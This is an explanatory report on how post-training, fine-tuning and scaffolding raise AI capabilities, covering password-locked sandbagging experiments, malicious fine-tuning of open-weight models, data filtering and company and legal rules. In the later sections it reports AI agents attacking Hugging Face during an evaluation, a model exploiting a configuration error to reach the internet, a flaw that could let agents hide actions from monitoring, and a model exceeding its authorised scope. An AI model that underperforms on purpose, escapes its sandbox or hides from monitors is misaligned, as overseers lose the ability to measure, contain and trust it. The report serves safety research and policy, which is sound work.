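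An ability hidden on purpose may be easier to recover than one that has stayed hidden naturally. The lock came from a short round of late training, and earlier research had found that more training can easily undo such changes. To check whether the timing mattered, Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models, with 18 million parameters, to apply simple functions to short strings of digits. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards, though the number was still small.

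The larger models had another advantage because the researchers had specifically trained them to do each task well with the password. That training probably made the skill easier to bring out than one that no training had exercised. A model whose weak performance is natural may also produce fewer successes for reinforcement learning to reward. The experiments cover only abilities that some prompt could reveal. Recovering a locked ability gives no evidence about what a model could do with new tools or after training that teaches it something new, which a tester may also need to know.

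### What does an improvement after training show?

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that every model they tried to unlock had a hidden ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which the testers did not know which models had one. The researchers came from FAR.AI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. One team supplied five models, two of which performed below their ability unless given a password, and a second team had to identify those two.

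At first, the testers mainly read transcripts and tried different prompts. They gave the models solved examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly. Prompts that seemed irrelevant raised ordinary models' scores, sometimes by more than they raised a locked model's. The testers classified only one of the five models correctly.

In the next phase, the testers could fine-tune the models. For a given test, they trained the model many times on one correct solution from a stronger model and kept the version that scored highest on the test. A single demonstration fully restored the performance of both locked models. For one of them, the testers ran out of time to try this on the relevant task, and the researchers confirmed the result later.

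The testers still classified only two of the five models correctly. Lack of time explains part of this, but ordinary models also improved after training. One gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, and the small reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks.

The size of a gain was also a poor measure of how much a model had been hiding. On a set of computer security challenges, training raised one locked model's score by about 35 points, while the password alone raised it by 13. The rest may have come from ability that even the password didn't bring out, or from skill that the training taught. Choosing the version that scored best on the test itself also tends to exaggerate gains. In tic-tac-toe, the training clearly taught the answer. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the demonstrated moves, and most models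 rose to nearly 100%.

A release decision may not depend much on whether training revealed an ability or taught it. If outsiders could do the same training, the developer needs to plan for the higher score either way. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train the model on the task itself to remove any underperformance, instead of relying on methods for detecting it.

Training on a different task was less dependable. One of the locked models underperformed on many tests, and training it on a single science demonstration raised its security score by 17 points. The other underperformed only on the security challenges, and training it on a demonstration from the reasoning tasks raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not improve its security score. The testers also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, but no model did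 better on the tests, and most scores got worse.

### From failed training to a missing ability

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes two ways to bring out a model's ability. In one, the tester writes prompts and scaffolding for a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to comply with requests without refusing. In the other, the tester fine-tunes the model for that particular ability.

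Prompting is more convenient because a developer can use one helpful-only model for many tests. It is enough if the problem limiting the model's performance would also appear during helpful-only training. Reluctance to do harmful tasks probably would, so a developer can remove it by including some of those tasks in the training. A model might also do badly because it imitates how a person would respond when a less human approach would work better, and general training may not change that habit. Fine-tuning for the specific ability can correct this kind of problem, but each ability needs its own data and training run.

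Suppose a tester has fine-tuned a model for a task and it still fails. To conclude that the model can't do the task, the tester has to assume that:

1. Whatever holds the model back on the test also held it back on the training tasks.
2. The demonstrations or rewards favoured better performance than the model was already giving.
3. The training had enough data, enough steps and workable settings.
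4. In reinforcement learning, the model succeeded often enough to give the training something to reward.

The assumption about the training tasks is easy to overlook. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains on five and tests on the other five. If the problem affects only one of the test tasks, training may not fix it, just as training on reasoning did not help the model that held back on security. Making the two sets more alike reduces this risk, but then the model may learn the skill from the training itself, as happened with tic-tac-toe.

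Good demonstrations become harder to find as models improve. People may be unable to show a model anything better than it can already do, or they may show it methods that suit people better than models. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did, so an agent trained to copy the experts might do worse. Rewards have a similar problem if human graders can't tell an excellent answer from an adequate one. For a while, people can compensate with effort, such as by spending a week judging or improving something the model produced in five minutes.

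Poor settings alone can make fine-tuning fail. In Kazakov and Javat's tests, Qwen3 did well on very hard mathematics with a small adapter but failed almost completely with a much larger one. A tester who had tried only the larger adapter would have badly underestimated the model. A reinforcement learning run may also fail only because the model had no successes to reward.

Some abilities may be impossible to train directly. Redwood Research describes a hypothetical model that can learn over the course of a month because its training on shorter periods generalises. The developer might have no effective way to train the model on month-long tasks, so fine-tuning might not reveal this ability.

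How far a failed attempt should change a tester's mind depends on how often the same training works when the ability is present. Suppose the tester thinks beforehand that there is a 30% chance the model has the ability. If the training brings out such abilities 90% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 4%

If the training works only half the time, the chance falls to about 18%, which may be too high for a dangerous ability.

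Researchers can estimate that success rate by experimenting with locked models, but nobody has a trustworthy figure for natural abilities. Both locked models in the exercise by Taylor and colleagues came from the same Llama model, and the researchers say they can't give statistical guarantees from so few cases. Redwood Research thinks recovering abilities from a varied set of locked models would be substantial evidence that the method works, because the theory predicts that light training should work whatever the cause of the underperformance. That seems reasonable for abilities that a model already has and fails to use, but it doesn't help with abilities that more training would create.

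### How large should the safety margin be?

Even a careful test will miss something, so a developer can add a safety margin to the result for capability that later enhancement could unlock. If the developer's limit is 40 tasks out of 100 and the margin is 8, a model that completes 32 counts as having reached the limit.

In METR's experiment with GPT-4, OpenAI's post-training added 25 points and METR's later improvements to the agent added 8. The smaller gain is a better guide to how much further a model could improve once its developer has post-trained it well, although METR left many techniques untried. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research estimating that elicitation improves a model as much as multiplying its training compute by five to twenty would. If developers increase training compute fourfold a year, that range corresponds to 1.2 to 2.2 years of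 growth. With a margin of that size, evaluators would flag a model a year or two before the compute trend alone suggested a problem.

A fixed margin of 8 points doesn't depend on why the model failed. Rewarding correct answers can turn rare successes into common ones, which can raise a score by far more than 8 points. A model that still fails after many attempts and well-designed training may have much less room to improve. A wider margin would make sense for tasks the model occasionally solves by sound methods, and a narrower one for tasks it still fails after good training.

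The margin also depends on how long it has to last and on who might improve the model. While the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve, so the margin only has to cover the time until the next test. A team of testers can also stand in for the people who might misuse the model. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they represent. Once the model's weights are public, no team can stand in for every researcher who might work on it, so the margin should be larger and allow for methods that nobody has invented yet.

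A large margin can make every model look dangerous. With a margin of 25 points, the developer in the example would have to treat any model that completed 15 tasks as if it had completed 40, even though many of those models would never reach 40. If every new model exceeds the limit, the limit doesn't help the developer decide which ones need safeguards, and the developer will be tempted to raise it.

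But the margin can shrink as testing improves. A team that has fixed the spurious failures, tuned the model for the task and built good scaffolding has already measured much of the possible gain, so adding the full margin would count that gain twice. This gives developers a reason to test thoroughly. METR also proposed checking margins afterwards, by having another team try to improve the model and by comparing its later performance with the projection. A few years of such comparisons would be a better basis for a margin than any of the figures above.

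### What testers reported in 2026

Developers describe their tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of the same weights. Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards for general release, and Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 to measure the underlying ability. Anthropic also made a helpful-only version without safeguards. Outside testers worked with versions that had harmlessness training, versions without it, or both.

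Helpful-only versions matter most where the finished model refuses. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on running a covert influence campaign, the fully trained model refused, so testing it alone would have measured little except its refusals. The helpful-only version still fell well short of being able to run such a campaign by itself.

The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored much higher on a test of this kind, within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people and seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models. The helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, scored higher than Opus 5 and slightly lower than Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5.

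Making a helpful-only version of a model removes its refusals but does not train it for the task. In the exercise by Taylor and colleagues, training against refusals brought out no hidden ability. A low score from a helpful-only model is therefore better evidence of what people could achieve with prompts than of what they could achieve with fine-tuning.

The same difficulty affects some of Anthropic's conclusions about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. It reached the same conclusion for Opus 5.5, partly because the model had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. This reasoning is sound if those weaknesses are real failures in METR's sense, but much weaker if light training could remove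 them.

Anthropic also looked for signs that a model wasn't making a proper attempt. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, quotes a passage about a check of 1,000 randomly sampled transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had another Claude model check them for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. This takes little effort and can find spurious failures that are visible in the text, but it can't show what the model would do after more training.

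The cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 also mention a wider "safety margin", but there the phrase refers to the filters that block risky requests, which Anthropic set strictly enough to block some harmless ones too. Strict filters make misuse harder, but they don't account for capabilities that the tests missed.

AISI's protocol covers better prompts, tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, scaffolding, and groups of models that criticise one another's work. Its examples don't include fine-tuning, though the list isn't exhaustive and AISI researchers took part in the exercise that recommended fine-tuning. The omission may be because outside testers often can't train a company's model freely.

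The protocol is stricter about how to run the experiments. Teams following it establish a baseline, run a pilot study and keep test answers out of the material they use to improve the model. They also report failed attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI considers which techniques different malicious actors could realistically use, because some have more technical skill or computing power than others.

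Fine-tuning after release can change what a model can do. The reasons to test a model again in AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) include fine-tuning for a specific domain and a developer's decision to offer fine-tuning as a service. Such a service lets customers who could previously only write prompts train the model on their own examples.

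## What changes when outsiders can train the model?

A developer that offers fine-tuning as a service keeps the weights, chooses which training methods to offer and can end the service. It has none of this control over someone who has downloaded the weights.

| | Use through a service | Fine-tuning through a service | Possession of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can improve the model | Users, with prompts, tools and scaffolding | Customers, with the training methods on offer | Anyone with the skill and hardware, by any method |
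| What the developer can see | Prompts and answers | Training data as well | Only what people choose to publish |
| Whether release can be undone | Yes, by closing accounts or withdrawing the model | Yes, by deleting the tuned versions too | No, because copies remain in use |

Developers have less control over hosted models than the table suggests. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that customers can use a fine-tuning service to override a hosted model's safeguards. People can also train other models on a hosted model's answers, as the s1 team did with Gemini's, and the developer can't take back those answers by withdrawing the model.

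The largest open-weight models need a lot of computing power just to run, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the risk at the frontier. But if one such group removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, people with much less skill can download it. Small adapters also reduce the computing power needed for some of this training. Mistakes are harder to correct in open-weight models than in hosted ones, because a developer can fix a hosted model for everyone at once, while corrected weights only help people who switch to them.

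### Why refusals are weak evidence

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated possible harm by measuring how often the model refuses dangerous requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) objects that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can change.

After a model is trained to refuse certain requests, its weights still contain most of the knowledge needed to answer them. When Wallace and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA stayed about the same.

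One test required long written answers about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score didn't measure its ability. After it was trained not to refuse and trained on biology, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

Refusals can also disappear by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training, so a company that adapts an open-weight model may weaken its safeguards without meaning to.

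### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a process they call malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, relevant data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was well below the company's threshold for it.

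OpenAI calls that threshold High. In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.

For biology, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the model to comply with harmful requests, search the web as it reasoned and answer specialist questions. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, where the model has to find hidden text by exploiting a deliberately vulnerable program or system. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

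They compared the tuned versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High. In biology, they also compared them with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

On OpenAI's biology tests, the tuned model beat o3 by one point on hands-on laboratory knowledge and did worse on the rest. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though some of the training data targeted that skill. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and web browsing, so the work drew out existing abilities more than it created new ones.

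The cybersecurity training achieved little. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain, and stayed below o3's. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. Removing refusals could not improve the results, because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, and browsing helped the tuned model make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so there was less left to gain, as in METR's experiment with GPT-4.

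Supervised fine-tuning and choosing the best of several proposed actions added no more than four points. Allowing many attempts could help more. Wallace and colleagues extended a fitted curve to estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges at least once. They thought an attacker might manage that many in a private test environment, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

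### The decision to release, and its critics

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this training. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near its level. OpenAI therefore thought the release was unlikely to add much to the biological capabilities already available in open-weight models.

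If anything, that comparison overstated gpt-oss's capabilities relative to the three other open-weight models, which had neither malicious fine-tuning nor, in the main tests, web browsing. They would probably have scored higher with them. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that when each release is compared only with existing models, a series of releases can reach a dangerous level without any of them standing out. If ten releases in a row each beat the previous best by three points, the last would score 30 points above the best model before the series.

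The judgment that the model was below High is harder to check. METR (2025) reviewed the method before release and noted that o3 had already passed the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The fourth, on finding mistakes in protocols, therefore seemed especially important to the classification. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance, but it did not share them or its reasoning. Outsiders can see that the tuned model usually scored below o3, but not how far o3 was from OpenAI's threshold for High.

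The review was also limited. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI approved the text before publication, and METR could recommend only steps that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and it was not asked to consider actors with more resources than the imagined attacker, such as a biology company that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the result. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine of them, but METR's table lists eight as adopted.

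OpenAI says it asked outsiders to review the method rather than repeat the fine-tuning because repeating it would have taken so many resources. The evidence available before release therefore came mainly from OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, although SecureBio helped test the tuned version.

Wallace and colleagues list reasons a determined attacker might do better than they did. Their training sets were fairly small, their scaffolding was simple, and they did not try more pre-training on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. A safety margin would also have to cover methods developed after August 2025.

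### Leaving the knowledge out of pre-training

If a developer keeps dangerous knowledge out of the weights, an attacker has to teach it to the model instead of eliciting it. OpenAI partly did this with gpt-oss by filtering hazardous material from its pre-training data and roughly halving several biology-related datasets. The halving seems to have made little difference. After gpt-oss was trained not to refuse requests, it did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model with similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved.

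In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested more thorough filtering. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For the most strictly filtered model, they used a list of keywords to remove about 8% of the pre-training documents and 9% of those in the final training stage. They measured the effect with biology questions that are related to biological threats but fairly harmless in themselves.

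The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, whereas a few hundred steps had undone earlier safeguards added in post-training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid the effects of a post-training method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material.

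Filtered models can still use information that someone gives them, and they did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding the scrambling method prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when O'Brien and colleagues both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The experiments also used small models without instruction tuning and multiple-choice questions. A stronger attack might have succeeded sooner.

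The 305 million tokens amount to only about 0.06% of the original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is small, but argue that good data would be harder to get than computing power. The harmless dataset and tests they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to make. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing needed to reverse the safeguard would cost less than $100 if suitable data were already available. Filtering therefore mainly hinders people who lack the data.

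Their own experiments support this. They trained protein sequence models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. This made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, and the effect grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. This cost more for larger models, but at most about $80 even for the largest.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make the effects of filtering last longer. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and filtered medical documents from the training data. At regular intervals during pre-training, they also trained the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical text the model had to train on before it predicted such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

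| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens |
| 521 million parameters | 0.12 million tokens | 1.58 million tokens |
| 1.03 billion parameters | 0.10 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens |

For the largest model, suppression made recovery take about 20 times as much text, or 2.09 million tokens, but that is still only about 0.01% of the model's pre-training text. Suppression also made the model's answers somewhat worse on biology, the closest subject that the researchers wanted to preserve. The token counts can't be compared directly with those from *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies measured recovery differently.

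Even so, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes careful filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text. It may be especially difficult in cybersecurity, because repairing software requires much of the same knowledge as attacking it.

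Filtering also takes useful knowledge away from legitimate users. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that the developer of a closed model could offer the public a filtered version and give trusted users a fully capable one. This is harder with open weights, because publishing the fully capable version gives it to everyone.

### The case for releasing weights

Much of what researchers know about elicitation comes from open-weight models. The comparisons by Yue and colleagues and the exercise by Taylor and colleagues relied on weights that Alibaba or Meta published. METR, by contrast, depended on OpenAI's service for any training of GPT-4.

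Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims. Nobody outside OpenAI repeated the gpt-oss training before the release, but a well-funded research group can now attempt it. Tse and colleagues add that organisations can run open-weight models on their own computers when data must stay private, adapt them to languages that large companies neglect, and use them to look for weaknesses in their own software.

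Publishing elicitation results can also help attackers, though researchers can limit what they share. Wallace and colleagues described their training only in outline and kept the tuned weights private. O'Brien and colleagues published their models but not the text they had filtered out.

Supporters of open release often argue that shared defence improves when more people examine a model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) counters that open-weight models favour attackers and that nobody can recall them after release. Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on the model and on how quickly defenders can use it. The research benefits are easier to establish, but the many experiments on small models show that many of these benefits don't require the most capable model available.

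### How developers tested open-weight models in 2026

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the model's developers removed the refusals from a copy of each release candidate. They tested these copies themselves and gave outside evaluators access to them, because anyone could remove the refusals after release. Testing these copies is much better than counting refusals, but it has the same limit as Anthropic's tests of helpful-only models.

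Tse and colleagues go further and say developers must run worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning before an open-weight release. They also want developers to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower measured ability than a hosted one, since outsiders can raise that ability and the developer can't restrict access later. Their framework carries some weight because several contributors work at Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models.

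Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the risk of misuse. Selected security partners first tested it under controlled conditions, then more people got access through a service, and the company published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. The framework's account omits the results of those evaluations and whether they included malicious fine-tuning.

Such tests are not yet a settled practice. The Singapore Consensus lists deliberately retraining models to be harmful before release among its priorities, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) includes realistic tampering tests among the unsolved problems. A staged release gives a developer time to run these tests while it can still withdraw the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can only warn users, offer a corrected version and ask sites hosting the old one to take it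 down.

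## How do company policies and laws treat post-training?

A rule that applies only to new base models will miss some of the largest changes in what models can do. Company policies deal with this mainly by testing models' capabilities, while laws are mainly based on the amount of computing power used in training.

### When a company has to test again

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a voluntary policy that lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards a model needs as it approaches them. The first version of each set fixed triggers for testing based on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. In an example from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, tripling both compute and efficiency raises effective compute ninefold.

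| Company | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months (2023) | A report on risks every three to six months, and a separate analysis of any released model that is significantly more capable (2026) |
| OpenAI | Every increase in effective compute of more than twofold, and after major breakthroughs in methods (2023) | New frontier models, updates with unexpectedly large gains, and major changes in how people can use a model (2025) |
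| Google DeepMind | Every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress, as an aim (2024) | New frontier models, and later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance (2025) |

Post-training could easily fail to set off a compute trigger, because it often adds little to the raw total. Its effect on effective compute depends on an estimate much like a compute-equivalent gain. The three-month rule closed this gap because it applied no matter how little compute the developer had used. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic's first policy included the rule specifically to track fine-tuning and similar improvements.

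Anthropic changed the testing interval in October 2024 to six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the previous, shorter interval had pushed teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objects that the company promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, when it could have promised to test at least every six months. Both the objection and Anthropic's reason for the change are fair. In a review of the first year, Anthropic admitted that its latest tests had finished three days late and that some had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step, an omission that matters more than the delay.

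Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, has no compute trigger and no separate trigger for post-training. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it must analyse any model it releases that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

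These conditions suit post-training better than a compute count does, because they apply however the model improved. But somebody has to notice the improvement first. If a fine-tuned version looks only slightly better, the company may skip the thorough tests that would have shown a larger improvement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

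OpenAI addresses this problem with two kinds of test. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes "Scalable Evaluations", which take few resources, and "Deep Dives", which are more rigorous and less frequent. Scalable Evaluations can show when a Deep Dive is needed, provided they measure a skill that the training changed. They would not have helped much with the locked model that underperformed only on security challenges, unless they included a security test and some training to bring out the skill.

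### How hard the testers have to try

Anthropic's first policy also called for testers to spend 1% of compute on elicitation and for the company to keep a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute between a tested model and a dangerous one. Both numbers look low in hindsight. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 3.6% as much compute as training DeepSeek-V3, so a tester with a 1% budget could not have reproduced it. A sixfold buffer covers only the bottom of the fivefold to twentyfold range in AISI's protocol.

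Anthropic dropped both numbers in 2024. Instead, testers had to match the effort expected of potential attackers and informally estimate how further scaling and research would change the results. Anthropic explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science was too immature to support a precise buffer. Its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

Version 3 is even less specific. Each Risk Report must give evidence about a model's capabilities and explain how the company judged the risk, but the policy does not require any particular amount of fine-tuning. If a report covers highly capable models and omits important information, an outside reviewer must assess the full version. Anthropic must choose reviewers who know how capability tests can mislead, so a good reviewer could object to weak elicitation.

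OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for testing versions of a model fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, testers use a version that rarely refuses, with the best scaffolding available, and adjust their methods to the access that outsiders will have. For models whose weights OpenAI plans to release, the framework's example of such an adjustment is fine-tuning for a specific danger, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Skipping this fine-tuning is reasonable for a hosted model as long as the weights stay secret and customers can't train the model themselves.

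The framework also treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, as AI Lab Watch notes. This is correct, but the framework doesn't specify how much to add to the result. Google DeepMind comes closer to an explicit margin. Its testers give the model scaffolding and other aids, and set an "alert threshold" below the dangerous level, so that a model should trigger a warning in one round of testing before it could reach the dangerous level by the next. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't set the size of the gap between the two levels.

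### OpenAI's restrictions on its own training

These policies were written mostly with release in mind, but a model that can run code may also do damage during training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and soon after, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested smaller models, and restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

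OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not previously covered every training run that used tools. It estimates that the new system adds about 20% to the computing needed to generate the model's outputs. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, generating outputs took 87% of the energy. If OpenAI's runs have a similar balance, monitoring would add roughly 17% to the total computing they need.

A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, now without internet access. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the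 weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

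The proposal most directly relevant to post-training is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. It would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI developers can't yet match the rigour of those industries.

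According to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, under OpenAI's guidelines developers should avoid rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in its tasks, and track whether it recognises when it is being tested. They should attack their own sandboxes (the closed environments where models run) and keep records that agents can't alter. According to the Chinese outlet IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model to write training data or grade answers. That would matter for distillation, because a fault in the teacher model could otherwise pass into other models unnoticed.

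The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release. By November, OpenAI had extended the principle to require a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. These changes are substantial and have slowed OpenAI down. But they mostly concern whether a model behaves well and stays contained during training, rather than how much ability the training adds. OpenAI also set these rules itself and can change them.

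### How California counts

Companies have written a second set of documents to meet their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California and EU law. It uses the laws' compute thresholds, whereas the Preparedness Framework does not depend on them. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. A critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* complains that the framework is weaker than the company's main policy and has no binding provisions on internal use.

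California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. A model can therefore cross the line long after pre-training has finished, as in this invented example:

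| Stage | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9.0 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.1 × 10^25 | 9.1 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning before release | 0.6 × 10^25 | 9.7 × 10^25 |
| More reinforcement learning for an update | 0.5 × 10^25 | 10.2 × 10^25 |

The first release falls below the threshold and the update exceeds it, although the last stage supplied less than 5% of the total. The developer would have to publish a transparency report when it released the update. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it would also have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

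How often post-training pushes a model over the threshold depends on how much compute it uses. If post-training uses 5% as much compute as pre-training, the model crosses the threshold only if pre-training used more than about 9.5 × 10^25 operations. If the two stages use equal compute, as a chart from xAI suggested for Grok 4, just over 5 × 10^25 operations of pre-training would be enough. A law that counted only the original training run would have missed a growing number of models.

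Once a model meets the law's threshold, its developer must publish a new transparency report for any "substantially modified" version. The law leaves large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial, so the company decides when to reassess a model, much as under version 3 of Anthropic's policy.

### Tools and the vetoed SB 1047

SB 53 counts only the operations used in training, so the change of harness that raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 36 points would add nothing to the total. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, also covered changes made without training. It defined a post-training modification as any means of changing a covered model's capabilities, including fine-tuning, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and combination with other software. Developers would have had to address the danger of such modifications in their safety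 plans. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model.

That definition matches the evidence better, since scaffolding and tools can improve a model as much as some kinds of training do. It is also much harder to apply, because a developer can count its own operations but can't foresee every program that customers will connect to a model, let alone what people will do with published weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

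### The European rules

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The total covers activities meant to improve the model before deployment, including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, so it partly accounts for cases where a large model generates training data for a smaller one. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a model that its own provider trains further still counts as the same model.

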